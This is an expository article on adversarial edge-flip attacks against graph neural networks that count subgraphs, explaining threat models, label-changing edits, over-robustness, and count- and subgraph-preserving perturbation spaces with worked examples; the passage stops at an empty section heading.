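# Graph attacks that preserve or change subgraph counts, and what they show about robustness

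## Graphs, graph neural networks and adversarial edits

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of items and the connections between them. Researchers apply these models to molecules, social networks and records of financial transactions. An adversarial attack adds or deletes a few connections to try to make the model predict wrongly.

Such an edit can also change the correct answer. If the task is to count the triangles in a graph, deleting one connection may destroy several of them, and the model's prediction should then change. A changed prediction is therefore evidence of a weakness only if the correct answer after the edit is known. Studies of graph attacks differ a good deal in how they determine that answer, and many simply assume it.

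### Graphs and patterns

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a friendship network, the nodes are people and each edge joins two friends. Most work on counting small structures uses simple, undirected graphs, in which edges have no direction, no node has an edge to itself, and two nodes share at most one edge.

The *adjacency matrix* $A$ is a table with one row and one column per node. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. A node's *neighbours* are the nodes it shares an edge with. Its *degree* is the number of neighbours it has, which equals the sum of its row in $A$. The *common neighbours* of two nodes are the nodes that share an edge with both.

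Each common neighbour of an edge's two ends forms a triangle with that edge. Adding up the number of common neighbours over all edges counts each triangle three times, once for each of its edges, so dividing the total by three gives the number of triangles in the graph. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) use this procedure in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* to get exact triangle counts for their experiments.

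The triangle is an example of a *pattern*, a small fixed graph whose copies one counts inside a larger graph. Many papers say *motif* instead. That word originally had a narrower meaning, according to Ribeiro, Paredes and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Subgraph Counting*: a structure that turns up more often in a network than in comparable random ones. Besides the triangle, five patterns matter for what follows:

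- the **2-path**, three nodes in a row with two edges;
- the **3-star**, a centre with edges to three other nodes and no edges among those three;
- the **4-cycle**, a ring of four nodes;
- the **4-cycle with a chord**, the same ring plus one diagonal, also known as a chordal cycle;
- the **4-clique**, four nodes with all six possible edges.

A pattern can be counted by its ordinary copies or by its induced copies, and the two counts can differ. An ordinary *copy* requires only that the pattern's edges be present. An *induced copy* also requires that the chosen nodes have no other edges among them. For example, suppose a graph is a 4-cycle with nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in ring order. If we add the chord between 1 and 3, the graph still contains a copy of the 4-cycle, because all four ring edges remain. It no longer contains an induced copy, because the four nodes now have a fifth edge among them.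 Adding the chord between 2 and 4 as well turns the graph into a 4-clique.

| Number of | 4-cycle | with one chord | 4-clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangles | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4-cycles, ordinary copies | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4-cycles, induced copies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-paths, ordinary copies | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2-paths, induced copies | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Induced and ordinary counts are the same for triangles and cliques, since these patterns have no room for an extra edge. The distinction matters for the other patterns, so a reader has to know which count a study uses. Campi and colleagues report attacks on induced counts. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2022) count ordinary copies of cycles in *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs*.

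### Message passing and its limit

Most graph neural networks work by *message passing*, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Every node starts with a list of numbers, a vector, that describes it (the type of an atom, say). If nothing is known about the nodes, they all start with the same vector.
2. Each node receives a message from each of its neighbours. A learned function computes the message from the vectors at both ends of the edge, and the node adds up what it receives.
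3. A second learned function combines the node's own vector with that sum and produces a new vector.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 several times. After $T$ rounds, or layers, a node's vector depends on everything up to $T$ edges away.
5. To predict something about one node, the model uses that node's final vector. To predict something about the whole graph, a *readout* function combines the vectors of all nodes, ignoring their order.

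In symbols, with $h_i^{(t)}$ for the vector of node $i$ after $t$ layers and $N(i)$ for its neighbours, steps 2 and 3 are

$$m_i^{(t+1)}=\sum_{j\in N(i)} M_t\big(h_i^{(t)},h_j^{(t)}\big),\qquad h_i^{(t+1)}=U_t\big(h_i^{(t)},m_i^{(t+1)}\big),$$

where $M_t$ and $U_t$ are the learned functions.

This design cannot count triangles. For example, it cannot distinguish a graph made of two separate triangles from a single ring of six nodes, a 6-cycle, if all the nodes start with the same vector. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so each receives two identical messages, and the update gives all twelve nodes the same new vector. The same happens at every later layer. The readout function therefore receives the same six vectors from either graph and returns the same output for both, although one has two triangles and the other has none. Huang and colleagues give the general result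 that no message-passing network can distinguish two separate cycles of length $L$ from one cycle of length $2L$.

Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, proved a much wider limit. By their definition, a family of models can count a pattern if, whenever two graphs have different counts, some model in the family gives them different outputs. Message-passing networks cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes, but they can count ordinary copies of stars. The number of stars depends only on the node degrees, which one round of messages is enough to compute. For example, a node of degree $d$ is the centre of $d(d-1)(d-2)/6$ ordinary 3-stars. The pair of graphs above illustrates both results for the 2-path, which is a star with two arms. Both graphs have six ordinary 2-paths, but the 6-cycle has six induced 2-paths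 and the pair of triangles has none.

The limit shows up in practice. Campi and colleagues trained a standard message-passing network, GIN, to count triangles in synthetic graphs of 30 nodes. On test graphs it was off by 2.6 triangles on average, about 13% of the true count. More powerful designs had much smaller errors. PPGN, which works with pairs of nodes instead of single nodes, was off by 0.014 triangles on average, and I²-GNN, which Huang and colleagues introduced, was off by 0.007. I²-GNN runs message passing separately on the surroundings of each node, and marks that node and one of its neighbours. The marks let it distinguish the two example graphs, because in a triangle a third node has edges to both marked nodes, and in a 6-cycle no node does.

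The theory guarantees only that some setting of such a model's parameters separates any two graphs with different counts. Training may not find a setting that counts correctly on all graphs, and low error on test graphs that resemble the training graphs does not show that it has. This uncertainty is one reason to attack such models.

### What the models predict

In *node classification*, the input is usually one large graph, and the model assigns a class to each node. The standard example is a citation network, where nodes are scientific papers, edges are citations and the class is a paper's topic. A few nodes come with labels, and the model predicts the rest. In *graph classification*, each example is a separate graph, such as a molecule, and the model assigns it a single class. In *counting*, the model outputs a number for each graph.

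The correct topic for a paper is a label that somebody assigned, and nobody reassigns it when a researcher deletes a citation from the dataset. The correct triangle count, however, depends only on the edges, so a program can recompute it after any edit.

### Threat models and budgets

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker may change, how much of it, when, and with what knowledge of the model. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division of attackers into three types by knowledge. White-box attackers have the model's parameters and the labels. Grey-box attackers have the training data and labels, so they can train a substitute model and attack that. Black-box attackers have neither the parameters nor the labels.

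Changes to the structure of a graph come down to *edge flips*. An edge flip adds one missing edge or deletes one existing edge. The *perturbation space* $\mathcal{P}(G)$ is the set of all edited graphs that the threat model lets an attacker produce from a graph $G$. Its usual limit is a *budget* $\Delta$, the largest number of edge flips allowed. If $A'$ is the adjacency matrix of the edited graph, the condition is

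$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta .$$

This is a *global* budget, since it covers the whole graph. A *local* budget limits the flips around each node. An attacker with only a global budget of ten could make all ten flips on one node's edges, but adding a local budget of two would force the attacker to spread them out. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines both kinds of budget with a list of "fragile" edges, the only ones that can be flipped. If the list contains only existing edges, the attacker can delete edges but not add them. A perturbation space can also have other conditions, such as keeping the number of triangles the same.

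An attacker can change a model's prediction for one node by editing other nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), an early and influential study, distinguishes the target node from the nodes the attacker controls. In its example, a fraudster hijacks some accounts and manipulates them so that the model misclassifies a different account. This is possible because message passing carries the effect of an edit to nodes further away.

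A *test-time* attack (or evasion attack) edits the input of a trained model. A *training-time* attack (or poisoning attack) edits the data before training, so the model learns from the edited data. Training-time attackers can sometimes change labels as well as edges, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives each kind of change its own budget. The two settings overlap in node classification, because the nodes to be classified often belong to the graph the model trains on, and an edit near one of them then also changes the training data. Zügner and colleagues therefore retrain the model on the edited graph before evaluating an attack.

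### The attack as a search

Most attacks are attempts to solve one maximisation problem:

$$\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal{P}(G)}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G),\,y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker searches the perturbation space for the edited graph with the highest loss. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* that the same formula covers both test-time and training-time attacks. In a test-time attack, the model has already been trained on the original graph, so $\theta$ is fixed. In a training-time attack, $\theta$ depends on the edited graph, and the attacker has to anticipate the result of training.

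The search is hard because the number of possible edits grows quickly with the number of flips allowed. A graph of 30 nodes has 435 pairs of nodes, so there are 435 ways to use one flip and more than 13 million ways to use exactly three. An edge is also either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it slightly, as one can change the brightness of a pixel. Attack programs therefore take shortcuts, such as making the most damaging single flip, then the next most damaging, until the budget runs out. Such a search can miss attacks that would work, and Liu and colleagues stress that failing to find an attack does not show that the model is robust.

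Even so, attacks often succeed with very few edits. Ngo and colleagues tested six published attacks on Cora, a citation network, with a budget of one change. The attacked model was a graph convolutional network, a common type of message-passing model, that had classified all the target nodes correctly before the edits. At test time, the attacks made it misclassify between 26% and 32% of them, compared with 13% for a crude baseline that picks its edits from degrees and node features. These figures compare the prediction after the edit with the label from before it, as does the formula above whenever $y$ is the original label.

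### An assumption taken from images

The idea that a small edit does not change the correct answer comes from research on image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by an amount matching the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier's answer changed. The two pictures look the same to a person, so both clearly show a panda.

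In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that small alterations to an image are "insufficient to change the true class", and they count an altered image as misclassified if the model's answer differs from the label that people gave to the clean one. Some of their alterations were large enough to notice, but a person with unlimited time could still recognize a cat in the altered picture.

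Zügner and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an edge flip cannot be made arbitrarily small and that people cannot inspect a large graph by eye. They therefore allowed only edits that keep the degree distribution close to the original, according to a statistical test. This constraint makes an edited graph look plausible, but it is weak evidence that the correct labels are unchanged. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues note in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges can rewire an entire graph without changing its degree distribution.

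A small budget also does little to ensure that a node's label stays correct. Gosch and colleagues observe that most nodes in real graphs have few neighbours, so a handful of edge flips can completely separate a node from its original neighbourhood. In a citation network, four flips can delete a paper's only two citation links and connect it to two papers from another field. Nobody can tell from a drawing of several thousand nodes whether the paper's old topic label still fits, yet most attack studies treat the old label as correct for every graph in the perturbation space, usually without saying so.

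## When an edge edit changes the correct answer

Whether the old label is still correct after an edit depends on how the label relates to the graph. Some labels can be calculated from the edges. Others are facts that the edges only give evidence about, and some are facts that no edge flip can change. An attack evaluation that works for one kind of label can give misleading results for another.

### Labels computed from the graph

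The number of triangles is a label of this kind, and so is whether a graph is connected, meaning that you can get from any node to any other by following edges. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that predicted whether a graph has one, two or three separate pieces. Adding an edge between two pieces merges them, so this can change the correct answer from three to two. A program can find the new answer by going through the graph once.

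For such tasks, an evaluation can allow any edit if it recomputes the answer afterwards. Otherwise, it has to exclude every edit that changes the answer. Campi and colleagues recompute the subgraph counts, and their attack searches for the edited graph on which the model's output is furthest from the new count.

The number of edge flips does not reliably show whether the correct answer has changed. Deleting one edge can destroy several triangles, while deleting twenty edges that belong to no triangle destroys none. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) gives an extreme case in which several insertions and deletions turn a graph into a copy of itself with some nodes swapped. Many entries of the adjacency matrix change, but the graph's structure stays the same, and so does its number of triangles.

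### Labels the graph gives evidence about

A paper's citations make some topics more likely than others, but they don't determine its topic. Suppose biology and physics are the only fields and are equally common, and each citation is four times as likely to go to a paper in the same field as to one in the other. If a paper cites two biology papers and we know nothing else about it, the odds are 16 to 1 that it is a biology paper. If an attacker replaces both citations with citations to physics papers, the odds become 16 to 1 for physics. Physics is then the best prediction a model can make from the edited graph.

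Gosch and colleagues treat the correct label as changed when an edit makes a different class the most likely one. They use a reference classifier as a stand-in for the ground truth to decide when this happens. An evaluation can then either exclude these edits or score the model against the new label.

However, the paper's text hasn't changed, so a person who reads it will still call it biology. The calculation also assumes that the paper's authors chose the citations, and someone who knew an attacker had added them would not count them as evidence of the paper's topic. So the right answer depends on whether the model is meant to find the most likely topic given the graph as it stands or to recover a particular paper's topic despite tampering.

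In other cases the edges change because the thing they describe has changed. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over a social media account and tries to go undetected. The account is no longer harmless, and its new connections may be the only sign of that in the graph. If the model still predicts "harmless", it is wrong, but an evaluation that uses the old label would count the unchanged prediction as robust.

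For most real data, researchers have no agreed way to recompute such labels. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that the ground truth is usually unknown, which has limited experiments of this kind to simple synthetic data or studies with human participants.

### Labels that edits cannot change

Adding friends doesn't change whether someone is a fraudster. Dai and colleagues describe a criminal who connects to other people on Facebook or LinkedIn as a disguise, because a credit model may give a good score to someone with many creditworthy contacts. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) simulates gangs that add new nodes and edges to a graph so that a detector will classify their existing fraud nodes as benign. The paper covers spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes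 a similar attack that places one carefully designed fake account next to another so that both pass as real.

In all these cases the old label is correct for every edited graph, and any change from "fraud" to "benign" is a real error, so an evaluation should allow any edit the attacker could make. Choi and colleagues let the gangs add nodes but not change existing connections, because changing those would take privileged access.

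*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each payment is a separate edge from one account to another. Within a budget, the attacker can redirect any payment in the network to a new recipient, but cannot change the sender. Few real launderers could redirect honest customers' payments, and the paper presents this attacker as a worst case.

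### Why preserving structure can understate risk

Requiring an attacker to keep the number of triangles fixed makes sense when the model has to predict that number, but it can exclude attacks that criminals use when the label is a fact such as fraud.

For example, suppose a launderer's account A pays account C, and both also deal with account D, forming a triangle. The launderer then opens account B and sends the money from A to B and from B to C instead. This removes the edge between A and C, which breaks the triangle. An evaluation that allows only edits that preserve the number of triangles would leave this attack out, unless the launderer also created another triangle elsewhere. Yet adding an intermediary is a standard trick, and it is one of the four kinds of edit that *TransXion* (2026), a collection of synthetic transaction data for testing money-laundering detectors, uses to make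 its simulated launderers harder to catch.

The effect on the measured risk can only go one way. If $\mathcal{P}^c(G)$ is the part of the perturbation space $\mathcal{P}(G)$ that keeps the count fixed, then

$$\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal{P}^c(G)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal{P}(G)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G),y\big),$$

because the worst graph in a smaller set cannot be worse than the worst graph in a larger set that contains it. With a fixed label $y$, both sides measure real errors. A model could withstand every triangle-preserving edit within the budget and still fail when a launderer reroutes one payment.

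Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue more broadly against restrictions that no real attacker faces. In one of their examples, a person illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers only want to see the fight and will accept obvious changes. Similarly, a malware writer can alter the program in any way that leaves it working. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a particular set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic case where those rules apply.

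Avoiding detection can be such a reason. Heijmans and colleagues penalise their attack for changing two totals: how often money goes from one account to another and back, and how often it goes round a loop of three accounts. They argue that a monitor tracking these totals would notice an attack that distorted them. The penalty is sensible if the bank tracks the totals, but otherwise it only makes the attack look weaker than it is. In both cases, changing the totals does not change the label.

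### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model classifies a graph correctly and somebody then edits the graph. The prediction may change or stay the same, and so may the correct label. With two classes, this gives four outcomes:

| | Correct label unchanged | Correct label changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction changed** | adversarial example (wrong) | justified change (right) |
| **Prediction unchanged** | justified stability (right) | over-robustness (wrong) |

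Gosch and colleagues use the term over-robustness when a graph model's prediction stays the same but should change. In research on images, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) calls the same kind of case an invariance-based adversarial example.

With more than two classes, or with counts, a prediction can also change to a new wrong answer. For example, an edit might reduce the number of triangles from six to four while the model's output drops from six to five. An evaluation therefore has to compare the prediction with the new correct answer instead of only checking that both have changed.

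Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated over-robustness with images of handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but models that are too insensitive still classify it as a 3. They also tested a model with a certificate, a proof that its predictions stay the same for all alterations up to a certain size. For 87% of test images, the proof guaranteed that the model would keep giving the original correct label. They then altered images within that size, aiming to change which digit people see. The model agreed with people's labels on 60% of the images altered by a program and only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people now read as a different digit.

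Training a model to resist small alterations can make it more likely to miss edits that change the correct answer. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that image classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to such edits than classifiers without that training.

Choosing a better budget does not generally solve the problem. For a budget to separate inputs that share the original's label from those that don't, every input with that label would have to be closer to the original than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure with this property is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a measure, one could classify any new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest known example. The number of edge flips lacks this property for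 triangle counts, since one flip can change the count and twenty can leave it unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack edits 100 graphs that a model had correctly sorted into two classes. The edits change the model's predictions for 40 graphs. They also change the correct label for 15 of those 40 graphs and for 10 of the other 60. These invented numbers show how far apart different scores can be.

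| | Correct label unchanged | Correct label changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction changed** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Prediction unchanged** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The usual score is the share of predictions that changed, which is 40%. Liu and colleagues use a similar definition of robustness, in which any change of prediction within the budget counts against the model. But the model is wrong on only 35 of the edited graphs (the 25 adversarial examples and the 10 cases of over-robustness).

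The usual score counts 15 correct predictions as failures and misses 10 wrong ones. These errors partly cancel out, so the score of 40 is close to the true number of errors, 35, even though it is wrong about 25 graphs. If there had been 15 cases of over-robustness instead of 10, the score and the true number of errors would both have been 40, but for different sets of graphs.

The usual score can also rank models in the wrong order. On the same 100 edited graphs, a model whose predictions never changed would score 0%, which looks like perfect robustness, but it would be wrong on the 25 graphs whose label changed. A model that was always right would change its prediction on exactly those 25 graphs and score 25%, so it would look less robust.

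Another possible score counts only the 75 graphs whose correct label stayed the same. The attack succeeded on 25 of them, or about 33%. This score measures how the model did on the label-preserving edits that the attack happened to make, not how often an attack would succeed if it had to preserve the label. Such an attack would search for different edits, and it might succeed on some of the 50 graphs where this attack failed or the 25 where the label changed. We know only that at least 25 of the 100 graphs have a label-preserving edit that fools the model.

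The usual score is wrong only when edits can change the correct label. If the label is a fixed fact, as with fraud, the "correct label changed" column is empty and the score is the true error rate.

### Counterfactual explanations

Researchers also look for prediction-changing edits to produce counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have had to be different for a model to give another answer. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. A common method is to search for the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction, which many attacks also do. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal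 and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual ones by their correct labels. An adversarial example should have the same correct label as the original, and a counterfactual example should have a different one. Suppose a search for edits finds that deleting one edge changes a model's answer from "connected" to "not connected". If that edge was the only link between two parts of the graph, the new answer is right and the edit shows what the answer depended on. If there was another route between the two parts, the new answer is an error.

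To find cases of over-robustness, one has to look for edits that change the correct label and then check whether the prediction stays the same. A search that stops when the prediction changes will never find these cases.

### When the edited graph is unlike the training data

Recomputing the label corrects the score, but a model may still fail on an edited graph because the graph is unlike any it was trained on, rather than because the attack chose an especially damaging edge. Researchers call this difference between training and test graphs *distribution shift*.

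Distribution shift can cause errors without any attack. *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization* (2024) describes an experiment on synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes, split evenly between two classes. The researchers trained several models on one graph and tested them on others, in which they had changed how likely nodes from different classes were to share an edge. Accuracy fell significantly, even though the researchers had assigned the labels themselves and so knew the correct answers.

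An attack with a large budget can cause a similar shift. Adding 15 edges to a graph that had 60, for example, increases its edge count by a quarter. Campi and colleagues give this as a reason for limiting the budget, because a limit controls how far the counts in the edited graphs move from the original counts.

How much the shift matters depends on the claim. Unfamiliar graphs are a fair test of whether a model has learned to count triangles, because the rule is the same for every graph. They are also fair in fraud detection if a fraudster could produce them. But a claim that a few carefully chosen flips are especially damaging needs a comparison, either with the same number of random flips or with unedited graphs that have as many edges as the edited ones. If the model does just as badly in these comparisons, the choice of edges probably had little to do with the failure.

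An attack can shift graphs away from the training distribution even when it keeps the correct answer fixed. Adding an edge between two nodes with no common neighbours creates no triangles, so an attacker can add many such edges without changing the triangle count. The edited graph may then have far more edges than any training graph with the same number of triangles.

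## Unconstrained, count-preserving and subgraph-preserving edits

Campi and colleagues define three perturbation spaces for attacks on models that count copies of a pattern in a graph. The largest contains all edge flips within the attacker's budget. A smaller one contains only the edits that keep the number of copies the same, and the smallest contains only those that keep the copies themselves the same. How much these restrictions limit the attacker depends heavily on the pattern and on how many edges the graph has.

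### Definitions

Let $H$ be the pattern, $\mathcal{S}(G)$ the set of its induced copies in a graph $G$, and $\mathcal{C}(G)$ the number of copies in that set. With a budget of $\Delta$ flips, the unconstrained space is

$$\mathcal{P}_\Delta(G)=\big\{\tilde G:\ \tfrac12\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_0\le\Delta\big\},$$

where $A$ and $\tilde A$ are the adjacency matrices before and after the edit and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries (two for each flip). The count-preserving space adds one condition:

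$$\mathcal{P}^c_\Delta(G)=\big\{\tilde G\in\mathcal{P}_\Delta(G):\ \mathcal{C}(\tilde G)=\mathcal{C}(G)\big\}.$$

The subgraph-preserving space replaces it with a stricter one:

$$\mathcal{P}^s_\Delta(G)=\big\{\tilde G\in\mathcal{P}_\Delta(G):\ \mathcal{S}(\tilde G)=\mathcal{S}(G)\big\}.$$

If the copies are the same, so is their number. The spaces are therefore nested, $\mathcal{P}^s_\Delta(G)\subseteq\mathcal{P}^c_\Delta(G)\subseteq\mathcal{P}_\Delta(G)$, and all three contain the unedited graph.

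Two copies are the same only if they have the same nodes and the same edges. For example, suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a 2-path with node 2 in the middle. Deleting the edge between 1 and 2 and adding one between 1 and 3 leaves a 2-path on the same nodes, but it is a different copy because node 3 is now in the middle.

The stricter condition makes failures easier to interpret. Suppose an edit destroys one copy and creates another, and the model's output drops by one. The output may reflect the lost copy but not the new one, or the model may have responded to something else. A subgraph-preserving edit neither destroys nor creates copies, so any change in the output comes from edges that don't affect the count.

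### A graph with five nodes

An example graph has nodes 1 to 5 and edges 12, 13, 23, 34 and 45, where 12 means the edge between nodes 1 and 2. Its only triangle is on nodes 1, 2 and 3, and a tail runs from node 3 through node 4 to node 5. The graph has three induced 2-paths, on the node sets {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}.

Five nodes make ten pairs, so there are ten possible flips.

| Flip | Triangles afterwards | Induced 2-paths afterwards |
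|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 |
| delete 12 | 0 | 4 |
| delete 13 | 0 | 3 |
| delete 23 | 0 | 3 |
| delete 34 | 1 | 0 |
| delete 45 | 1 | 2 |
| add 14 | 2 | 4 |
| add 15 | 1 | 6 |
| add 24 | 2 | 4 |
| add 25 | 1 | 6 |
| add 35 | 2 | 4 |

Four flips keep the number of triangles: deleting 34, deleting 45, adding 15 and adding 25. But deleting 34 cuts the graph into two pieces, and adding 15 creates a 4-cycle through nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5. Campi and colleagues call the edits in the two smaller spaces semantic-preserving, but that name is accurate only when the task is to count the pattern in question. If the task were to count the graph's separate pieces, deleting 34 would change the correct answer from one to two.

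Only two flips preserve the number of induced 2-paths, and each replaces one copy with another. Deleting edge 13 destroys the 2-path on {1, 3, 4} and turns the triangle into a new 2-path on {1, 2, 3}. Deleting edge 23 also turns the triangle into a 2-path, but destroys the one on {2, 3, 4}. No single flip keeps all three original copies, so with a budget of one flip, the subgraph-preserving space contains only the unedited graph.

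For triangles, the two preserving spaces differ once the attacker has two flips. Deleting edge 12 destroys the triangle on {1, 2, 3}, and adding edge 35 creates one on {3, 4, 5}. The graph still has one triangle, but in another place. The next table gives the number of graphs in each space, including the unedited graph.

| Space, for triangles | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|
| unconstrained | 11 | 56 |
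| count-preserving | 5 | 21 |
| subgraph-preserving | 5 | 14 |

Seven of the 21 graphs in the count-preserving space have their triangle in a new place. In each case, one flip destroys the old triangle and the other creates a new one. An attack that makes one flip at a time and requires every step to keep the count will never find these seven graphs, because either flip alone changes the count.

One also cannot find the two-flip edits by combining the four single flips that preserve the count. Adding 15 or 25 alone preserves it, but adding both creates a triangle on {1, 2, 5}. Conversely, adding 14 creates a triangle on {1, 3, 4} unless the attacker also deletes 34.

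### What a single flip does to each count

If nodes $i$ and $j$ have $c_{ij}$ common neighbours, adding an edge between them creates $c_{ij}$ triangles, and deleting an existing edge between them destroys $c_{ij}$. A single edge flip therefore preserves the triangle count only when $c_{ij}=0$.

A 4-clique containing $i$ and $j$ also contains two of their common neighbours, joined by an edge. Flipping the edge between $i$ and $j$ therefore changes the number of 4-cliques by the number of edges among their common neighbours. If $i$ and $j$ have three common neighbours, no two of which share an edge, adding an edge between $i$ and $j$ creates three triangles but no 4-clique.

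Induced 2-paths are different because one flip can both create and destroy copies. Consider what adding the edge does to $i$, $j$ and any third node $k$:

- If $k$ has an edge to exactly one of $i$ and $j$, the three nodes go from one edge to two, which creates an induced 2-path.
- If $k$ has edges to both, they already form an induced 2-path, and the new edge turns it into a triangle.
- If $k$ has an edge to neither, there is no induced 2-path before or after.

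Let $x_{ij}$ be the number of nodes adjacent to exactly one of $i$ and $j$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the number adjacent to both. Adding the edge $ij$ changes the number of induced 2-paths by $x_{ij}-c_{ij}$, and deleting it changes the number by $c_{ij}-x_{ij}$. For example, when we delete the edge 13 from the five-node graph, the path 1-2-3 becomes induced because node 2 is a common neighbour, and the path 1-3-4 disappears because node 4 is adjacent to node 3 but not node 1, so the count stays the same.

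We can also write the change as $d_i+d_j-3c_{ij}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees without the edge between $i$ and $j$, because $x_{ij}=d_i+d_j-2c_{ij}$. Schein (2026) uses the same quantities in *Exact Realization of Edge and Induced Three-Vertex Subgraph Counts* to study which combinations of counts are possible. There, adding an edge moves the densities of edges, ordinary 2-paths and triangles in the direction $(1,\ d_i+d_j,\ 3c_{ij})$, with degrees and common neighbours expressed as proportions.

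Adding an edge between $i$ and $j$ can both destroy and create induced 4-cycles. It destroys every one in which $i$ and $j$ are opposite corners, because the new edge is a chord. There is one such cycle for each pair of non-adjacent common neighbours of $i$ and $j$. The new edge creates an induced 4-cycle for each induced three-edge path between $i$ and $j$. For example, adding the edge 15 to the five-node graph closes the path 1–3–4–5.

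Adding an edge can only create cliques, and deleting one can only destroy them. A single flip that preserves the number of cliques therefore creates none and destroys none, so with a budget of one, the count-preserving and subgraph-preserving spaces are the same for triangles and for 4-cliques. This also holds for ordinary copies of any pattern, because adding an edge never removes an ordinary copy. It can fail for induced copies, which depend on absent edges as well as present ones, because one flip can destroy some induced copies and create the same number of others.

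These formulas only involve nodes close to the flipped edge, and Campi and colleagues prove a general version of this. The *diameter* of a pattern is the largest distance between any two of its nodes, which is 1 for a triangle and 2 for a 4-cycle. If the pattern has diameter $d$, every copy that contains both $i$ and $j$ lies within distance $d$ of $i$. To update the total, a program only needs to count the copies in that part of the graph before and after the flip and add the difference. It can use the same comparison to check which copies have survived.

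### How many flips the constraints allow

Campi and colleagues attacked random graphs with 30 nodes in three communities. Two nodes in the same community share an edge with probability 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the community, and nodes in different communities do so with probability 0.1. The table shows how many of the 435 possible flips satisfy each constraint on average. It includes two patterns not yet mentioned, the 3-path (four nodes in a row) and the tailed triangle (a triangle with one more edge leading to a fourth node).

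| Pattern, induced copies | Flips that keep the count | Flips that keep the same copies |
|---|---|---|
| 4-clique | 411 | 411 |
| 4-cycle with a chord | 244 | 242 |
| triangle | 205 | 205 |
| 4-cycle | 89 | 74 |
| tailed triangle | 27.9 | 27.6 |
| 3-star | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| 3-path | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2-path | almost none | 0.02 |

An attacker who has to preserve the 4-cliques can still use 94% of all edge flips, because a flip creates or destroys a 4-clique only if the clique's other five edges are already present. Preserving the triangles excludes a little more than half of the flips.

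Almost no single flip preserves the induced 2-paths. A flip leaves every copy unchanged only if both $c_{ij}$ and $x_{ij}$ are zero, so the two nodes can have no neighbours except each other. This is rare in graphs where a typical node has four or five neighbours. The average of 0.02 is one allowed flip per fifty graphs.

The gap between the two columns shows how often a single flip destroys some copies of the subgraph and creates equally many. This happens in about 15 of the 89 count-preserving flips for 4-cycles and in the large majority for 3-stars.

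These differences matter when comparing attack results between patterns. A model that withstands every subgraph-preserving attack on 3-stars has faced an attacker with one or two choices at the first step, whereas for 4-cliques the attacker had about 411. Campi and colleagues similarly attribute the low success of some of their attacks on 2-paths and 3-stars to spaces with almost no elements.

### The effect of density

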